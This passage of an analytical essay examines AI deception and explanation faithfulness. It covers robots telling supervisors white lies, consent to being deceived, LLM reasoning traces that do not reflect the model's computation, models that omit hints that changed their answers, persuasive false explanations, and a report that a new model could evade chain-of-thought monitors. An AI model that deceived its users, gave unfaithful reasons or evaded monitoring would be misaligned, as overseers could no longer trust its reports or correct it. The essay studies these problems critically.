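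*Sociology of emotion and affect*, an editorial, describes research by Persson and colleagues in five Swedish dementia homes, where care workers let residents decide what the robot was. Some residents thought it was a real animal, some thought it was fake, and several seemed content to leave the question open, much as children do with dolls. Others grew angry because they felt staff had manipulated them into playing with a fake animal. A carer who judges the practice by the residents who enjoy it could easily overlook the angry ones.

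### Two court cases about silence

Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor hasn't told the whole truth. They cite two English cases but describe both inaccurately.

In *Slater v Baker and Stapleton* (1767), a surgeon and an apothecary broke a patient's partly healed leg again and fitted a new device to stretch it. The patient won £500. The court based its judgment on unskilful treatment and the lack of consent, although Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that it treated the surgeon's intentions as malpractice. Other surgeons had testified that breaking the leg again without consent was improper. The court added that a patient should know what is about to happen so that he can take courage.

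In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon didn't warn a patient that an operation on her spine carried a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. He operated competently, but she suffered that damage. She brought a civil claim, and the House of Lords held him liable by three votes to two. Chakraborti and Kambhampati wrongly write that the court found him "guilty" and call the patient the defendant. They are right that she didn't have to prove she would never have had the operation, but the judges relied on a finding that, with a proper warning, she wouldn't have had it when she did.

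The second case shows a gap in the earlier test for misleading omissions, which considers only whether the person ends up with a worse plan. The operation would have carried the same risk on another day, so on average the missing warning made the patient's choice no worse. The majority still gave her a remedy, largely because the surgeon had a duty to let her decide for herself. An omission can therefore wrong someone even if it passes the test. For example, a supervisor might want to know about the rubble behind the east wall because she is responsible for the building, even if knowing wouldn't change the medic's route.

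In both cases, the patient won because the doctor had said too little about what would be done to the patient's body. The cases therefore don't support the idea that medicine's long experience favours deception, but they also don't settle what a robot owes its supervisor, who isn't its patient.

### Can someone agree in advance to be deceived?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati doubt whether people can consent to deception for the greater good, and wonder what the user agreement would look like. But people do sometimes agree to be deceived. Poker players agree to let each other bluff, and someone who is often late may ask a partner to set the kitchen clock ten minutes fast. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily. A user who knows their willpower is weak might want that.

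Individual consent would also suit a public divided into two camps over white lies, because allowing or banning them for everyone would override one camp. If the robot asked each supervisor beforehand, it could give the shorter explanations to those who agreed and the truth to the rest.

People who know the robot sometimes lies will stop believing its true statements too. Suppose the door to both short corridors is shut on 10% of occasions, and the robot always reports this. On another 4.5% of occasions, the door is open but the robot says it is shut, as a white lie. A supervisor who has agreed to this policy knows that only 10/14.5, or about 69%, of these reports are true.

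Now she has to send a medic to the supply room. The route through the door has a cost of 2, and the other route has a cost of 10. Suppose the total is 12 if the medic tries the door, finds it shut and has to go round. If the robot reports that the door is shut, trying it anyway has an average cost of 0.31 × 2 + 0.69 × 12 ≈ 8.9. This is less than 10, so she should ignore the report. But the report is true 69% of the time, and the medic's journey then has a cost of 12, when it would have been 10 if she could have relied on the robot.

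She and the robot could instead agree that, when the connection is poor, "door shut" means "take the detour, details later". This code is as short as the lie but wouldn't deceive her, because she would know what it meant. She would also know not to rely on it when planning a trip to the supply room. If brevity is the only reason for the lie, she doesn't need to consent to deception.

Consent to real deception makes more sense when the false belief is the purpose, as with the diet assistant. Even then, the user agrees to a general kind of lie and can't check whether a particular one is within the limits. If the assistant tells them the restaurant is closed, they can't object, because they don't know it's open. The agreement would at least need to restrict the subjects the assistant may lie about, let the user end it at any time, and require the assistant to disclose its lies afterwards.

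Other people may also act on the lie. The diet assistant's user might tell a friend the news about the restaurant, and the medic who takes the long way round hasn't agreed to anything. In the story about the rented home, the owner was presumably happy with the recording, but the guests had no say in it.

A signed agreement isn't always much better. Rosero and colleagues recount how test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum took pictures of people at home, including someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images to train software, and some of the images ended up in social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the people in the pictures had accepted this kind of image collection in their user agreements. They may well have agreed without imagining such pictures. People asked to accept unspecified white lies would find it even harder to imagine what they were agreeing to, because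 the robot couldn't list the lies in advance without spoiling them.

### Approval and permission

Even a survey without this one's faults couldn't establish whether a lie is permissible. If 60% of people approve of white lies, they have at most consented to being lied to themselves, and the robot may be talking to one of the other 40%. People who approve may also be wrong about how much harm the lie will do, or may be judging it as someone who gains from it. Disapproval doesn't settle the question either, because it could be right for a robot to send a murderer the wrong way even if most people object to robots that lie.

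Surveys are more useful for finding out what people expect, which affects whether a statement deceives them. If all supervisors knew that robots tripled their time estimates, they would divide by three and nobody would be misled. The 2019 survey had no questions about expectations. It also had no respondents in Dave's position. An answer from someone in that position would count for more than those of 147 onlookers, provided that he knew about the supply room before answering.

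## Language models whose stated reasoning may not be the reason

The robots in the survey gave false information even though they had the true facts. A language model can give reasons for a plan without having any list of facts to check them against. It produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. If someone asks it for a route through the damaged building, it generates both the route and the reasons for it this way.

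Before answering, reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 produce a long passage that resembles a person working through the problem. People call this passage a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Users may see the passage, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model wrote after the answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that users shouldn't rely on the passage to judge whether the answer is right. They prefer the neutral name "intermediate tokens".

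### What the training rewards

Developers typically train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check:

1. The model makes many attempts at a problem, each with reasoning text followed by an answer.
2. The program checks the answer.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that ended correctly, and less likely to produce the others.

The program doesn't check the reasoning text, so a passage full of mistakes earns the same reward as a sound derivation if the answer is right. This training doesn't make the text readable either. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese, and DeepSeek retrained it on tidier English. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the answers became less accurate and nobody measured any improvement in the text's validity.

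Developers also train models to produce text that people approve of. These people can't see the computation behind the text, so they can reward an explanation for being clear and convincing but not for being faithful to that computation. The warehouse robot's messages had the same weakness. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suspect this training is why explanations written after the answer are so persuasive.

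### Traces from the wrong maze

R1's reasoning text can run to pages of ambiguous English, which makes it very hard to check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models on a planning task where a program can check every step. The task is to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid where some cells are walls.

A standard search algorithm called A\* solved each training problem and printed a trace of what it did. It always examines the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the line "create 2 3 c1 c2" means the search has reached cell (2, 3), one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal. A "close" line means it has finished with a cell. The models learned to produce such a trace and then a path. A checker replayed each trace and rejected it for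 any error, such as stepping into a wall or closing a cell the search hadn't reached.

The researchers then made a second set of training data by swapping the traces between problems. Each maze still came with its correct path, but the trace described a search of some other maze. All the models trained on 500,000 problems, and some then got further training that rewarded only correct paths. In the table, "valid trace" is the share of working paths that came after a valid trace.

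| Training | Mazes without loops: working paths | Valid traces | Random walls: working paths | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Correct traces, then rewards | 89.6% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped traces, then rewards | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

Producing a trace helped greatly, even when the trace was for a different maze. On mazes with random walls, these swapped traces worked much better than the correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried mixing correct and swapped traces, which gave the lowest accuracy. They suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. A larger model pretrained on ordinary text gave broadly similar results.

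In one case, rewarding correct paths made the traces less reliable. Before the rewards, the model trained on correct traces for random walls produced a working path with a valid trace on about 46% of problems (0.562 × 0.811) and a working path with an invalid trace on about 11%. Afterwards these figures were 39% and 50%, so the whole improvement came from paths that followed invalid traces.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if valid traces reliably went with correct paths, the figure of 97.7% would be 100%, but 97.7% is already a close connection. In a separate test on longer problems, the share of valid traces among working paths fell from 88% to 52%. But the checker rejects a whole trace for a single error, and longer traces have more places to go wrong. At five tokens per line, a trace of 4,000 tokens has 800 lines, so a model that followed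 the search almost perfectly, with one error per 1,200 lines, would still have about half of these traces rejected.

The length of a model's reasoning trace is also a poor guide to how hard the problem is. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a model trained on complex mazes that then had to cross open space with no walls nearby. A\* would need very little computation for this, but the model often produced extremely long traces, sometimes until it reached its length limit.

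In the terms used for planners, these experiments test whether the trace is true, not whether it is faithful. A swapped trace is neither, because it describes a search of a different maze and so can't describe how the model solved this one. But a model could produce a valid trace and find the path in some other way, and an invalid trace, including its mistakes, might still have influenced the path. To find out whether the trace influenced the path, a researcher would have to change part of the trace and see whether the path changed.

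### The text people like and the text that helps the model

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares how useful reasoning text is to a model with how understandable people find it. The task was to answer questions about overlapping events, such as where else an employee worked during a certain period. The researchers trained four models on R1's reasoning text, summaries of it, explanations of it, or short traces that a program built from the correct facts. They also showed examples to 100 people, 25 for each kind of text.

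R1's text led to the most accurate answers in three of the four models, and the program's short traces generally led to the least accurate. People's ratings went the other way. On a five-point scale, they gave R1's text between 3.3 and 3.5 on various measures of clarity and consistency, and the short traces between 4.6 and 4.9. They rated the mental effort of the task at 4.65 with R1's text and 2.31 with the short traces. (The paper calls these figures medians, but they look like averages.)

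The short traces scored 4.86 for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion. But a rule-based program wrote those traces, so they couldn't show how any model reached its conclusion, and people were instead rating how well the text justified the answer.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained small models on deliberately incorrect traces. On the questions about overlapping events, one model got 64% right after training on incorrect traces, 53% after correct traces and 60% after no traces. On questions from a search engine, the same model got 26% right after correct traces and 20% after incorrect ones. Training on correct traces therefore sometimes makes answers more accurate, but not reliably.

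### Does the text help people spot wrong answers?

People who can't check a plan themselves may use the reasoning text to decide whether to trust it. Palod and colleagues tested this with difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight of R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

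| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Text rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion, repeated by Kambhampati and colleagues, that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the reasoning text accepted more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, by about four points. Each figure is based on roughly 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. That includes the seven-point improvement from seeing both sides,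 although that result is promising enough to test again.

The last column is more worrying. It shows how often people thought the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument got the highest ratings, but another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after R1 had answered, so it couldn't be a report of R1's reasoning. A developer who chose explanations by asking users what helped them understand the system would choose the one-sided argument.

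### Hints that the answer leaves out

A more direct test of faithfulness is to give a model information that changes its answer and check whether its explanation mentions that information. For example, a researcher could ask for a route on the pool map, then ask again, adding that the supervisor likes the south corridor. If the route changes to the south corridor and the stated reason is that it's shorter, the explanation has left out what changed the answer.

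*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a large test of this kind that used exam questions instead of plans. Twelve reasoning models answered 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a suggestion from the user or information about the grading. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. The reasoning text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another. As the title suggests, the concern is with what appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, because a user who sees only the answer then can't know about the hint.

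In some of these cases, the hint may have had no effect. The study counted a model as influenced if its answer matched the hint, but a model that was going to be wrong anyway would sometimes choose that answer by chance. The large differences between models are harder to explain this way.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests. In one, reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary language models, but the only hints used were ones that invited the model to agree with the user. Other researchers shortened the reasoning text, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. This resembles the test of moving the skull in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The results depended on the model and the task, so we can't judge from a good score on exam questions whether a model's reasons for a route are faithful.

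### False reasons from a language model

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led study of 589 people, tested how much it matters whether false feedback comes with a reason. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), got feedback from an AI system and could then change the rating. Some people got only a label, true or false, while others also got a reason. The feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. The researchers produced the reasons by having GPT-3, an older language model, complete sentences such as "This is false because", including for headlines that were true.

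Most of the harm came from the false label, which by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72.

The paper also finds deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading them. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But honest feedback often agrees with what people already think, which leaves less room for change. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, either.

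Few things protected people:

- **Reflection.** People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less affected, as far as the study could detect.
- **Knowledge.** People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation.
- **Trust in AI.** People with less trust in AI were less affected by false labels, but this gave them no extra protection against the added reasons.
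- **Bad logic.** Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reason, even if true, wouldn't have established the label.

For true headlines, the effect of bad logic was almost as large, at 0.31 points, but not statistically significant. It is therefore too early to conclude that bad logic matters only for false headlines. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, though they didn't test whether this works.

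Such lessons would do little to help the supervisor catch the pool robot's lie. If the door to both short corridors really were shut, the detour would be the best route, so the robot's argument is valid and the supervisor has to check the door itself. Every false explanation that passes the model reconciliation test is valid in the same way, because the test requires the plan to be best if the updates are true.

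### Can incomplete reasoning text still be useful?

Reasoning text can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability", or how well someone can oversee a model by reading its text. For example, the text can reveal signs of cheating to a monitor even if it omits other influences on the answer.

But the reasoning text is better evidence that a model copied a leaked plan than that it didn't. Suppose a model copies a leaked plan on 10% of tasks, and its reasoning text mentions the leak in half of those cases but never when the model hasn't copied. A mention then proves that the model copied. If the text doesn't mention the leak, the chance that the model copied falls only from 10% to about 5% (5/95).

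Developers use reasoning text in this way. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal. It also acknowledges that models like Astra could evade its monitors, a finding based mainly on tests that instructed the model to do so. Gizmodo quotes the company's safety card for Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. A monitor may therefore miss more on a new model than it did on an earlier one.

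Kambhampati and colleagues accept that people may be able to interpret some reasoning text, but they call this accidental and expect it to become rarer as developers reward only correct answers. That is a good reason for users not to base their trust on the text. It's a weaker argument against monitoring it, because a monitor can be worth running even if it catches only some failures.

### When there is no agent's model

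The definitions used for planners assume that someone can read the agent's model. A language model may have learned a lot about buildings and rubble, but that knowledge is spread over billions of numbers rather than written as separate statements. Asking the language model to write out its planning model wouldn't solve this, since the result would be more text of the same kind as its stated reasoning.

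| Definition | Does it still work? |
|---|---|
| Foil | Yes. The person can still name an alternative. |
| Acceptable explanation | Yes. It depends only on the person's reaction. |
| Misleading omission | Yes, if someone else knows the true costs. |
| Faithful explanation | The meaning is the same, but it takes experiments to test. |
| True explanation | No. There is no agent's model for the statements to hold in. |
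| Minimal or monotonic explanation | No. There is no list of differences to search. |

The losses are serious because the truth restriction requires the agent's model, and acceptability, the easiest criterion to measure, allows false statements. Lies also become harder to distinguish from mistakes, since most definitions of lying depend on what the speaker believes.

### Checking the plan instead

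Kambhampati and colleagues argue that trust in a plan should come from checking the plan itself. In their approach, called LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes plans and a separate program checks them. Suppose the language model proposes that the coffee robot go to the kitchen and draw coffee. The checker starts from the initial state, applies each action in turn and finds that the robot doesn't have a staff card when it needs one. The language model receives this result and adds "take card" at the start. The new plan passes, and the check doesn't depend on the reasons the language model gave for it.

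Someone still has to write the planning model that the checker uses and keep it up to date. If the model doesn't include the broken coffee machine, the checker will approve a plan that fails. When the machine works, the checker would still approve the more expensive shop plan, because it tests only whether a plan works. To reject that plan, the system would have to search for a cheaper one. Valmeekam and colleagues also checked that the paths through their mazes worked, but not that they were the shortest.

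A checker's planning model also makes some of the lost definitions usable again. The system can compare that model with the person's mental model, search for a minimal or monotonic explanation, and count a statement as true if it holds in the checker's model. Such an explanation would justify the plan but would not show why the language model proposed it.

However, checking only the plan doesn't protect the person from a false reason. If a language model recommends the detour to the pool because "the door to both short routes is shut", the checker will approve the detour. The supervisor may then trust the reason more because the plan passed the check, and again send someone the long way round to the supply room. To prevent this, the system would also have to turn each factual claim in the explanation into a statement it can look up in the checker's model.
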